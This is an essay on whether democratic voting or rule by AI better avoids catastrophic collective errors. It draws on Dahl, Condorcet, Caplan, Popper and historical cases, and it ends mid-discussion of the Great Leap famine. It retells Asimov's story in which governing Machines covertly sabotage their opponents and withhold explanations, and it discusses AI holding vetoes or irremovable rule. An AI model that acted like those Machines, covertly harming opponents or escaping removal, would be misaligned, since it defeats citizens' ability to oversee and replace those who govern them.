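# Democratic government and the risk of catastrophic collective mistakes, compared with rule by AI

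## Elected government, guardianship and rule by AI

Democracy leaves public decisions to the people who must live under them, and they sometimes choose badly. At worst, they make a catastrophic collective error, which is a decision that a group reaches by its own accepted procedure and that causes mass death, lasting loss of freedom or comparable harm. A very old proposal for preventing such errors is to give power to those who know best. Some writers now want to give that power to artificial intelligence, and in November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were arguing about the idea in public.

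Suppose a country of fifty million people votes next Sunday on whether to release a self-spreading vaccine, a weakened live virus that passes from person to person and immunises those it infects. The disease it would end kills 30,000 people a year, and polls put support at 60 per cent. The government also runs an AI system that has forecast the effects of public policies for ten years, and 97 per cent of its high-stakes forecasts have come true. It now predicts that the virus will regain its strength within two years and kill three million people. Scientists cannot check the forecast by Sunday, and nobody can recall the virus once it is released.

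Often a warning like this would be enough, with no change in who governs. If a year is long enough to check the forecast, waiting would mean about 30,000 more deaths. The expected deaths from going ahead are three million multiplied by the probability that the AI is right. The two figures are equal at a probability of one per cent, so a voter who gives the AI even a two per cent chance of being right has reason to wait. The system's record justifies a higher estimate than that, though perhaps one well below 97 per cent, since it has never forecast anything of this kind before. The harder question is whether anyone should be able to stop voters who hear all this and still intend to vote yes, perhaps because they distrust the company that built the system or have lost children to the disease, and whether a machine should have that power.

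### What a democracy consists of

Majority rule is only one part of democracy. In *On Democracy*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) describes a fair way of making laws. Before a law passes, all citizens have the chance to make their views known, and there is room for discussion, negotiation and compromise. If these fail to produce agreement, the proposal with the most supporters wins. A country in which 60 per cent of voters chose to jail the leaders of the other 40 per cent would be following majority rule, but it would no longer be a democracy.

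Dahl lists six institutions that a country needs, at minimum, to be democratic: elected officials; free, fair and frequent elections; freedom of expression; sources of information that the government does not control; the right to form independent associations, including parties; and full citizenship for the adults who live there permanently. The elections are meant, among other things, to give citizens equal votes and removability, the ability to replace whoever governs them without violence. Citizens of a large country cannot all sit in the assembly, and Dahl sees electing top officials and dismissing them at a later election as the only workable, though "highly imperfect", way for citizens to control them.

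Dismissing an official requires someone to replace them, which is why a democracy protects its opposition. This protection came late; according to Dahl, people long regarded organised parties as divisive and subversive. In the 1790s, Thomas Jefferson and James Madison found that opposing the Federalist government inside Congress was not enough and that they had to remove it from office, so they built a party that reached down to the smallest voting precincts.

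Dahl's six institutions do not include courts. But several of them are rights, and a right against the government gives little protection unless another body can overrule the government. Dahl does say elsewhere in the book that courts tend to be more independent in democratic countries. He also warns that every actual democracy has fallen short of the ideal.

In the vaccine example, a yes on Sunday need not be final, even if no AI holds any power. Newspapers can print the forecast and opponents can campaign on it. A court might suspend the release until ministers respond to the forecast. If the government went ahead and was wrong, it would probably lose the next election, but three million people would already be dead.

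### Guardianship

Plato gave the classic argument for taking decisions away from the crowd. In *The Republic*, Socrates describes a ship whose captain is taller and stronger than any of the crew but is a little deaf, rather short-sighted and knows little about navigation. Readers usually take the captain to represent the people. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has studied navigation, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says it can be taught. They drug the captain, seize the stores, and call whoever helps them a pilot. They call the one person aboard who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds a "star-gazer" and a good-for-nothing. Socrates adds that such a pilot should not have to beg the crew to let him steer, just as a physician should not have to beg for patients.

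This kind of government is called guardianship, meaning rule by those supposedly best qualified, who do not answer to the ruled. Dahl adapted the term from Plato's "guardians". *Democracy and Its Critics* (Dahl 1989) treats guardianship, alongside anarchism, as an adversary of democracy and gives it two chapters, one setting out the idea and one criticising it. Believers in guardianship need not think that rulers matter more than other people. In *On Democracy*, Dahl has them promise equal concern for everyone's good and claim only to know better how to achieve it. He finds two claims in their case. One is that some group knows much better than the rest what government should aim at and how to get there. The other, which does not follow from the first, is that the same group is so devoted to the public good that the rest can safely give it sovereign power.

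Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile under military rule, tests the case for guardianship on nuclear weapons policy. He chose it as the policy where guardianship would be most convincing, because the questions are highly technical and a mistake could kill more people than a mistake in any other policy. He argues that guardianship fails even there, because when to threaten retaliation and whether to carry it out are moral questions on which weapons experts have no special training. The experts had also made mistakes within their own field. American planners put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, as critics had predicted, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982 the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply.

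Some of these objections apply only to human experts. Dahl observed that specialists are ignorant outside their specialty. He proposed testing anyone who claimed to have the complete science of government by asking them to state their policies in a dozen fields and having experts in each field mark the answers. He was sure that no human discipline would pass. A general-purpose AI plausibly could, which is a large part of why people are again considering guardianship, an idea Dahl thought he had refuted.

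Dahl's point about the surrender of power does apply to machines. Voters can take back the authority they delegate to a president, but guardians, Dahl says, would receive it permanently, leaving the people no recourse except revolution. He therefore endorses the old adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". Shaveko replies in *The democracy and substantive justice* that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have in greater measure, and questions whether universal suffrage is morally valid. Dahl could accept that some people are better at governing, since he denies only that anyone is so much better qualified as to deserve complete and final authority.

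### Machines as guardians

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov (1950), *I, Robot*, is an early fictional account of rule by machines. It is set in 2052, when four computers called the Machines plan the world economy, one for each region of the Earth. They are designed not to harm a human being. War, unemployment and famine have ended. People still hold every office, though one regional official admits that his job is largely a sinecure. Nobody is forced to obey the Machines, but people follow their directions because they know it is the wisest course.

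Then small faults appear, such as a surplus of steel and a canal two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks for an inspection, but the director of research tells him that no human could carry one out, because engineers used each generation of artificial brain to design the next, ten times over. Byerley asks a Machine, which answers only that the matter "admits of no explanation". The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the faults are deliberate. The Machines have extended the rule against harming a human being into a rule against letting harm come to humanity. They have concluded that humanity cannot do without them, so they are quietly damaging the people and companies that oppose them.

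A short story is not evidence of how real machines would behave, but Asimov saw that people can keep every title and legal power after losing the practical ability to say no. In the story just before this one, Calvin says that a robot would make the best possible head of government, incapable of tyranny or corruption, and that it would leave after a decent term, whereas the Machines have no term.

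The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and the allocation of land. A singleton could be a friendly superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, or a democratic world republic whose inhabitants elect its government, so the people living under one may or may not be able to remove their rulers.

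Any singleton could solve problems that defeat a world of rival states, especially arms races. Bostrom warns that a bad one could ruin a whole civilisation. When a single country adopts a ruinous system, others overtake it, its people emigrate, and reformers can point to better-run neighbours. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so these checks are missing. He adds that surveillance and similar technologies might make a singleton permanent.

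Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers, or the people it affects, intend. A system can be superintelligent but poorly aligned. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates makes a similar point about people. He says that great crimes come from gifted natures ruined by a bad education, since weak natures are hardly capable of great good or great evil. The same worry applies to the vaccine forecast. Ten years of correct predictions are good evidence of the system's ability, but weaker evidence of what it would do with power, because it has never had any.

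People disagreed about how close AI had come to superintelligence by late 2026. In *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) describes breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning that had convinced insiders that superintelligence was imminent, and models that some of the companies' employees thought too powerful ever to release. But *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a June essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues for letting AI make most high-stakes decisions while conceding that the AIs of the time lacked stable preferences and were not yet fit for the job.

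### How much authority an AI might have

"Rule by AI" covers arrangements that have little in common. The vaccine case separates four of them.

| Role of the AI | What it does about the vaccine | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Publishes its forecast and its reasons | Voters, ministers and courts, simply by disagreeing |
| Executor of delegated tasks | Runs the release, and halts it unasked if illness passes a limit that parliament has set | Parliament, by moving the limit or taking the task back |
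| Holder of a veto | Blocks the release, whatever the vote | Nobody, unless the law provides an override |
| Ruler | Decides whether there will be a vaccine, a vote or some other policy | Nobody |

Under AI-guided authority, an AI advises and humans keep both the legal and the practical power to refuse its advice. They can easily lose the practical power. If ministers have followed the AI's forecasts for thirty years and dismissed everyone who could have produced a rival forecast, they still have the legal right to refuse but no other forecast on which to base a refusal. In Asimov's fiction, the Machines rule a world like this.

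A veto-holder or a ruler has AI-held authority because its decision takes effect without human approval. An executor is harder to classify. It also acts without asking, so in a narrow sense it holds authority over each act, but people can cancel its delegation. Dahl draws a comparison with medicine, where a patient may sensibly follow a doctor's recommendation without giving the doctor the power to decide whether treatment goes ahead. According to Mills, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that society will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and people who share this view point to self-driving cars. A self-driving car is an executor as long as someone can take it off the road. Critics fear that delegating tasks like driving will gradually lead to a handover, the deliberate transfer of society's most important decisions.

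An AI that can only veto decisions can still cause deaths. If the forecast is wrong, the block will lead to 30,000 deaths a year for as long as it stands, and those deaths will attract less notice than an epidemic would. Much also depends on who decides which questions the veto covers. A legislature that confines it to self-spreading organisms, and can repeal it, gives up far less power than one that lets the AI judge for itself what counts as a catastrophe. An AI with that broader power could block a tax or an election, though it still could not start anything. Dahl's standards for democracy include citizens' control of the agenda, which only a ruler would take away entirely.

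### A ruling AI and a human who rules through one

Suppose a president cancels a scheduled vote and cites an AI system's forecast. Only the president's office can question the system, and only the office's engineers can retrain it. The president is the ruler in this case, though newspapers would call it rule by AI, because the office could have suppressed an inconvenient forecast or ordered another.

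Rule by an AI and rule by people who control one call for different remedies. An AI that faithfully does what the president intends is well aligned with one person but may be disastrous for everyone else, and making it more obedient would only give the president more power. Bostrom describes both a superintelligent machine that governs and a state, small group or individual that gets superintelligence first and uses it to harm or dispossess the rest of humanity. The writer Santiago Ramos, who calls democracy "a bet on people", describes a milder version in which technocrats draw their authority from AI and leaders consult it as ancient kings consulted oracles. Leaders who can choose which AI to consult, or decide what its answers mean, still rule.

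A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if the president and the AI disagreed. If the president could overrule the AI, alter it or switch it off and remain in office, then the president rules. If the army, the banks and the ministries would go on following the AI, the president holds an office much like Byerley's. Who rules can change over the years without any vote or decree, and it may be very hard for outsiders to tell.

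## How majorities reach disastrous decisions

Suppose the country in the vaccine example votes yes, the count is honest, and the virus then regains its strength and kills three million people. The error is collective because the procedure worked as its designers intended, so cleaner elections would not have prevented it.

Similar disasters can happen without a mistake by the voters. If army officers seize the laboratory and release the virus, the deaths follow from a coup. If a health minister releases it without asking anyone, the mistake is the minister's, though that is less clear if voters knew the minister was reckless and handed over the power anyway. A sound decision can also end badly, because whether voters made a mistake depends on what they knew or could have found out. If the chance of the virus regaining its strength had been one in 10,000 on the best evidence, the expected deaths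 from release would have been 300, against 30,000 a year from the disease. Voting yes would then have been right, even if by bad luck the virus regained its strength and killed three million people.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued that large majorities should hardly ever be wrong. His argument concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct whatever anybody thinks. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right and that this chance is above one half. He also assumed independence, meaning that learning that one voter is right gives no clue about whether another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

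If three voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.166 and exactly two with probability 0.408, so the majority is right about 57 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent. With 101 voters, the number of right votes averages between 55 and 56 but commonly varies by five either way, which can bring it below the 51 needed. With 1,001 voters, it averages about 550 and usually varies by only 16, so it almost never drops below 501.

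The theorem also implies that if voters are wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 voters is right about 16 per cent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 about 0.1 per cent of the time. Condorcet's reasoning therefore supports democracy only if voters are right more than half the time.

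### Errors that voters share

Real voters' errors are not independent, even when a secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never meet may still have read the same misleading report or learnt the same mistaken concepts, so if one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

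Suppose a false belief spreads through the country on one question in ten and lowers every voter's chance of being right from 55 to 45 per cent. A large electorate will almost certainly be right on the other nine questions and wrong on that one, so its accuracy cannot rise above 90 per cent however many people vote.

| Number of voters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time | 55%, with a 10% chance that a shared error lowers everyone to 45% |
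|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 54.0% |
| 101 | 84.4% | 15.6% | 77.5% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 1,000,001 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

This kind of problem is easy to miss. In the last column, the correlation between any two voters is below 0.5 per cent, because the false belief is rare and shifts each person only a little. Suppose instead that shared circumstances put everyone's accuracy at 51 per cent on half of all questions and at 57 per cent on the other half. The average accuracy and the correlation would be the same, yet an electorate of millions would almost never be wrong, because voters' accuracy never falls below 50 per cent. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews formal work which found that voters' competence and the correlations between pairs of them do not determine how accurate the majority will be.

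*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general version of the result. As a group grows, its chance of error approaches the probability that shared circumstances push its members' chance of being right below one half. Weaker influences can greatly slow the group's approach to the truth but don't prevent it. At a correlation of 0.1 between votes, the vote share of a thousand people varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. The same arithmetic applies to a thousand copies of one AI model.

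### Ignorance and bias

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation of why voters know so little about policy, which economists call rational ignorance. Learning takes time, and one vote among millions almost never changes the result, so a voter gains next to nothing by studying policy.

The rational ignorance argument is weaker for catastrophes because it explains the behaviour of selfish voters much better than that of public-spirited ones. Suppose the vaccine vote is close enough for one vote to have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding it, and the AI is right that release would kill 6 per cent of the population. A voter who switches from yes to no then reduces their own risk of death by six in a billion, which is too little to make most people read a technical report. But the same switch saves, on average, 0.3 of a life across the country, which seems well worth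 an evening's reading.

Ignorance by itself may also do little harm. If 20,000 of a million voters know the right answer and the rest vote at random, the random votes split almost evenly and the right side wins with about 510,000 votes. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation. It can fail if the uninformed voters share even a mild prejudice. If they lean 52 to 48 towards the wrong side, the right side gets only about 490,000 votes and loses.

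The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that voters' mistakes lean in one direction. His main evidence is a 1996 survey that put the same questions to 250 economists with doctorates and 1,510 other Americans. The two groups differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. For example, 47 per cent of the public said "too many immigrants" was a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80 per cent of the economists said it was no reason at all. Caplan's longer paper of the same title sorts the public's errors into four biases: people underrate markets, underrate dealings with foreigners, mistake employment for prosperity, and think the economy is in worse shape than it is.

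Caplan doubts that rational ignorance can explain this, since ignorant people ought to be unsure, and many voters are confident and even angry. He thinks some false beliefs are pleasant to hold. A person may ruin their life by underestimating the dangers of drink, but suffers no extra harm from being wrong about immigration. Voters can therefore sincerely want what is best for the country, as Caplan thinks most do, and still be careless about finding out what that is.

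The survey is better evidence that the public and economists disagree than that the public is wrong. To test whether the gap arises because economists are rich, secure and right-wing, Caplan adjusted for income, job security, sex and race, which narrowed it only mildly, and for party and ideology, which widened it slightly. But economists also share a training, and if that training contains a mistake, their agreement proves little, for the same reason that a large majority's may. Some of his other evidence doesn't depend on economists' judgment, because anyone can look up the answer. In one survey, 41 per cent of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, and only 14 per cent named Social Security.

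None of these errors is a catastrophe, and a country can survive a poor trade policy for a long time. But they undermine the assumption that voters do better than chance. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that, without specific evidence that voters are competent, the theorem's conditions are unlikely to hold. They become likely if better reasoners' votes count for more, but that requires someone to decide who reasons better.

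### Short horizons and people without a vote

Voters who know all the facts may still choose a disaster if they or their leaders consider only some of its harms. Suppose that an election is due in a year and that the vaccine virus would take two years to regain its strength. Releasing it would let the government campaign on a year without the disease instead of having to defend the 30,000 deaths that came from waiting. Parties give some protection, because they usually outlast their leaders and will have to face the voters after the harm appears. This works only if voters can still trace the harm to the decision. When the harm takes thirty years to appear, most of the people responsible will have retired.

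Other costs fall on people who cannot vote. Suppose the virus would turn dangerous only in a neighbouring country with a different climate. The home country would save 30,000 lives a year and lose none, so perfectly informed voters could vote yes out of self-interest. Children and people not yet born are in much the same position as the neighbours, although many voters care about their own children.

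The jury theorem does not help in such a case, because it assumes that votes can be judged against a correct answer, and here the correct answer depends on whose lives count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty about presidential elections, where it may be unclear whether voters should be asking who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. A majority can be very good at judging who would best satisfy citizens' preferences and still do terrible harm.

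### The case for large and diverse groups

Epistemic democrats defend democracy partly because they think it finds better answers than its rivals. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the core claim as being that large democratic bodies are better than small undemocratic ones at identifying what is factually correct. Spiekermann has also defended this claim in a book with the political theorist Robert Goodin.

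The best-developed form of this view is a jury theorem proved by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann. In it, misleading evidence sometimes makes voters more likely to be wrong than right, though good evidence more often does the opposite. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the probability that the evidence points the right way, instead of approaching certainty as in Condorcet's theorem. This result still supports the case for democracy, because a small ruling council that reads the same misleading reports as everyone else has the same limit on its accuracy and also makes random errors that a large electorate would average out.

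That comparison assumes that the council's members are no more competent than other people. Three experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach the right majority decision about 90 per cent of the time. If 98 people who are each right 55 per cent of the time join them, the figure falls to about 88 per cent. If 998 such people join, it rises above 99.9 per cent. Larger numbers can therefore make up for a lack of skill, provided that errors are independent and the newcomers are right more than half the time. If Caplan is right, ordinary voters meet neither condition on some economic questions, and adding more of them there makes a correct majority decision less likely.

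The French political theorist Hélène Landemore bases her argument more on diversity than on numbers alone. According to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, she holds that deliberation among people who think differently outperforms individual experts, however capable. Rost adds that her argument concerns people who share a human way of thinking, and that nobody has settled whether the advantage would hold against an agent whose abilities differ in kind from theirs.

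Landemore's argument draws on Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which reports that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of able problem solvers beat a team of the best individual performers. A small example, adapted from Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), shows how this can happen. There are four plans, A, B, C and D, in rising order of quality. Ana can improve A to B and C to D. Ben can only improve B to C. Ana does better on average, but ten copies of Ana starting from plan A all get stuck at B. If Ana works with Ben, she takes A to B, he takes B to C, and she takes C to D.

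Page wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability is true "just as 1+1 = 2 is true". The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes fails alone and that, until the group finds the best answer, some member can always improve on its current one. The whole pool working together therefore always finds the best answer. Hong and Page also allow unlimited copies of each solver. With six distinct solvers, Thompson notes, a random team of fifty will almost certainly include all six, the best one among them, while the "best" fifty drawn from ten thousand will be fifty copies of that one solver.

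Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which a team of ten randomly chosen search procedures beat a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, but the teams she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the value of randomness in search, which computer scientists already knew.

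For a theory of democracy, the theorem's assumptions about people matter more than the copies. The theorem assumes that everyone ranks the possible answers in the same way and that nobody makes a plan worse. But voters often disagree about what counts as better, and a persuasive speaker can easily talk an assembly out of a good plan. Romaniega replaces some of the assumptions with ones he considers more realistic and derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. He argues that this would support giving more power to the competent, but his result depends on its assumptions just as Hong and Page's does. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes more cautiously that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

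Work on correlated votes offers a better defence of diversity. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can become more accurate when the errors of different groups run in opposite directions, even if some voters are poorly informed. A country whose two halves read rival newspapers, each wrong in its own way, may decide better than one where everyone reads the same fairly good newspaper. This defence depends on the two halves making different mistakes, not on people always improving one another's plans. Different mistakes are least likely when everyone relies on a single source of facts.

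### The Athenian vote on Sicily

In 415 BC the Athenian assembly, which was open to all adult male citizens, voted to send a fleet to Sicily. Thucydides writes in *The Peloponnesian War* that most Athenians had no idea how large the island was or how many people lived there. A Sicilian ally, Egesta, had asked for help against its neighbours and promised to pay for it. The assembly sent envoys to see whether the money existed. They came back with sixty talents of silver, enough to pay sixty ships for a month, and with a report "as attractive as it was untrue" that the temples and treasury held plenty more. The assembly voted to send sixty ships under three generals, including Nicias, who opposed the expedition, and Alcibiades, who hoped it would make him rich and famous.

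Five days later the assembly met again to discuss equipment, and Nicias asked it to reconsider the whole plan. He warned that Athens would be leaving enemies close to home, and that Sicily was too distant and populous to hold even if Athens conquered it. He urged older citizens not to vote for war out of fear of looking like cowards, and asked the presiding officer to hold another vote. The Athenians had once changed their minds after a second debate, when they withdrew an order to kill the men of Mytilene. This time Alcibiades told them that the Sicilian cities were disunited rabbles and that the navy could always bring the army home.

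Nicias saw that he was losing and tried to discourage the voters by telling them that the expedition would need at least a hundred warships and 5,000 heavy infantry, along with archers, grain ships and a great deal of money. Instead, the Athenians decided that such a large force must be safe and gave the generals whatever they wanted. Two years later the Syracusans and their allies destroyed the fleet and the army. They held at least 7,000 prisoners in stone quarries, where each man got half a pint of water and a pint of grain a day.

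The most obvious cause of the Athenian decision to invade Sicily was false evidence that all the voters shared. Everyone in the assembly heard the same report from the city's own envoys, so a larger assembly would have been no wiser. Nicias did warn that the money Egesta had promised was readier in talk than in fact, so there were grounds for doubt. But Thucydides writes that the few who disliked the plan kept quiet for fear that voting against it would look unpatriotic. Citizens who were unsure therefore saw almost no opposition, and may have taken this as further evidence that the plan was good. A secret ballot might have helped, though it could not have corrected the envoys' report.

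Rational ignorance fits the case less well, because many of the men voting expected to sail and could die if they chose wrongly, although a single vote among thousands would still hardly change the result. Overconfidence fits better, since old and young, soldiers and civilians all erred in the same direction. There is some sign of short-term thinking, because the common soldiers wanted wages "at the moment", but they also expected conquests that would fund their wages for ever. The harm to people without a vote is easier to document. Athens forced subject cities to supply men and ships, and the Rhodians had to fight the people of Gela, a city that Rhodes had helped to found.

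How much the vote contributed to the disaster is less certain. Thucydides was in exile when the assembly met, and he disliked the politicians who led Athens in those years. Elsewhere in his history, he blames the failure less on misjudging the enemy than on the leaders at home, who were too busy competing for popularity to support the force properly. Athens recalled Alcibiades to face charges, and he fled to Sparta and advised the enemy. Near the end the army could still have sailed away, but after an eclipse of the moon most of the soldiers asked to wait. Nicias refused even to discuss leaving until twenty-seven days had passed, a delay the assembly had not voted for.

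TheCollector's *How Athens Lost the Peloponnesian War With the Sicilian Expedition* draws on the historian Donald Kagan to argue that the Athenians were not so ill-informed. It says the original sixty ships were an ordinary commitment, and Nicias's bluff turned a limited mission into a huge gamble. The war continued after the defeat, until 404 BC, and Drokalos's *The Sicilian Expedition Reconsidered* (2022) re-examines the common view that Sicily was the main reason Athens lost. The decision to enlarge the force was still a clear collective error. The assembly had heard one of its own generals argue against the expedition, and it responded by voting to send more men. Thucydides writes that when survivors brought the news home, the citizens turned on the orators who had promoted the expedition, "just as if they had not themselves voted it".

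## Correcting mistakes by removing those in power

The philosopher Karl Popper defended democracy without claiming that majorities choose well. He thought political theorists since Plato were wrong to start by asking who should rule. Anyone who starts there will be tempted to answer "the wisest", which leads to guardianship. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he asked instead how to organise political institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage".

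Popper (1987), in *On the Theory of Democracy*, calls a state a democracy if its people can get rid of the government without bloodshed, and a dictatorship if they cannot, whatever the state calls itself. Denmark is a monarchy and a very good democracy, while communist East Germany was not a democracy at all, though it called itself the German Democratic Republic. In his view the people do not rule anywhere, because governments do. But a government that the people can remove has a strong incentive to keep them content.

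Like Dahl, Popper did not think majority rule was enough. He calls rulers tyrants if they fail to protect the institutions through which a minority can work for peaceful change (quoted in Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force*, 2010).

### Why voters need not be wise

Popper dismissed the old saying that the voice of the people is the voice of God as a "classical myth". His argument requires voters to notice, more often than not, when a policy has failed, but not to know beforehand which policy will work. Most of what Caplan and others have found about voters' ignorance therefore does not refute it.

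Suppose half of all possible governments are bad and voters choose each new one at random. They also judge incumbents poorly, dismissing a bad government at 60 per cent of elections and a good one at 30 per cent. In the long run, the country would have a good government two-thirds of the time. Without elections, it would have an even chance of a good government and would have to keep whichever it got.

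If these voters dismissed good and bad governments equally often, elections would not help them. The example also assumes that the country survives its bad governments. Half of the first governments are bad, and the voters can do nothing about the harm until the next election.

Some evidence suggests that removing a government helps even when the election was close. *Electoral Turnovers*, by Marx, Pons and Rollet, uses all presidential and parliamentary elections worldwide from 1946 to 2018 to compare countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with countries where the incumbent narrowly won. Since a small swing could have reversed either result, the two groups should be similar in other respects. Countries that changed their government did better on several measures of performance.

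The three economists explain in a VoxEU column that they had reasons to expect the opposite. New leaders have less experience, and a change of government can unsettle policy and the civil service. They think turnover helps because it gives leaders stronger incentives to perform. Their result supports Popper on ordinary government in countries that hold elections, but it does not show that the new leaders reversed any particular mistake.

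### From harm to a change of course

Correcting a mistake by removing those in power takes several steps. Suppose the country in the vaccine example has released its virus, and people in one province begin to die. Doctors and journalists have to spread the news. Voters then have to connect the deaths to the release and to the ministers responsible for it. Finally, either the ministers have to change course, perhaps by paying for a treatment or closing the province's borders, or voters have to replace them with people who will.

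The process cannot start until the harm appears, and it may never start if the harm falls on people without a vote. News of the harm may not spread because a government censors it or local officials are afraid to report it. In the vaccine case, a provincial health director who had campaigned for the release would have a reason to record the deaths as pneumonia.

Voters can find it hard to assign blame. The ministers could say that the original disease had mutated by itself, and nobody might be able to prove otherwise for some months. Popper worried more about coalitions. Under proportional representation, which gives each party seats in proportion to its votes, several parties usually govern together and none is fully responsible for what the government does. A large party can lose its majority and stay in office by forming a coalition with a small one. Popper preferred two large parties,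 because a clear defeat forces the loser to examine its mistakes. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the United States has two large parties and still often divides power between them, so American voters also struggle to tell whose policy failed.

Popper observed that even when the blame is clear, voters often keep a bad government because the opposition is weak and they believe no alternative would be better. China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025) describes what Popper called the paradox of democracy, that a democracy can vote itself out of existence, as the German parliament did when it handed its power to Hitler's cabinet. Popper wanted constitutions to forbid changes that would endanger their democratic character. Project Syndicate argues that his definition also gives no guidance when the people losing office are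 the ones who believe in democracy.

### The Mytilene decree

In 427 BC the Athenian assembly reversed a decision within a day. Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos, had revolted against Athens and lost. The assembly voted in anger to kill all its adult men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship telling Paches, the Athenian general there, to carry out the order at once. By the next morning many citizens regretted the cruelty of the decree. According to Thucydides, Mytilene's ambassadors and their Athenian friends noticed this and pressed the authorities to hold a second vote. The authorities agreed because they could see that most citizens wanted one.

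Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, spoke for it a second time. Diodotus replied that sparing everyone but the ringleaders was better policy, and told the assembly not to be guided by pity. He narrowly won the show of hands. A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first. The ambassadors gave the crew wine and barley-cakes and promised them a large reward, so the men ate while they rowed and slept in turns. The first crew had not hurried, given its errand. Even so, Thucydides writes, Paches had read the decree and was preparing to carry it out when the second ship arrived.

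The Athenians corrected their mistake without removing anyone from power, because the assembly was itself the ruler and could vote again. The voters knew what they had ordered the day before, so they had little trouble learning what had been done or who was responsible. Mytilene was saved because the victims had people in Athens who could speak for them and because the rules let a majority change its mind. Luck also helped, since the second ship would have arrived too late if the first crew had rowed as hard.

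The correction was also incomplete. On another motion by Cleon, the assembly executed more than a thousand men whom Paches had sent to Athens as leaders of the revolt, and Athens took most of the land on Lesbos. Second debates do not always help, either. Twelve years later, the assembly reopened its decision to send a force to Sicily and voted to send a larger one.

### The Great Leap famine

Famine is a good test of Popper's argument because it develops over months, governments can usually stop it, and there have been enough famines to look for a pattern. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the Indian economist Amartya Sen states that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He argues that famines are easy to prevent, for example by giving the poor paid work so that they can buy food. Rulers do not starve, so they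 may not act unless elections, opposition parties and newspapers put pressure on them. India had famines until the end of British rule. The last major one, which Sen saw as a child, was in Bengal in 1943.

Sen contrasts India with China, where the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to raise output very quickly, led to the largest famine on record. He estimates that nearly 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961, while other estimates range from 16.5 to 45 million. The policies behind the famine stayed in force for three years.

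China had enough food to prevent most of these deaths. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that even after the state had taken its share, the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food it needed to avoid mass starvation. But the government had set each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, and could not easily adjust it, so the regions where the harvest fell furthest below expectations lost too much of their grain. Meng, Qian and Yared attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths to this system.

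Fear made matters worse by leading officials to send false reports. In 1957 the Communist Party invited criticism and then punished about half a million people as "rightists", many of them government employees. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) compared about 1,400 counties and found that where the purge had been harsher, officials exaggerated harvests more and took more grain from farmers, and more people died. To check whether harsher purges had simply struck counties that were already heading for trouble, the study also used the timing of the Communists' conquest of different counties in the civil war. Counties that happened to come under Communist control later had more purge victims and more famine deaths.

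In 1958, China's reported national harvest was 88 per cent too high. Between 1957 and 1959, actual output fell by 13 per cent while the amount the state took rose by 40 per cent. The central government received reports of success from places where people were about to starve.

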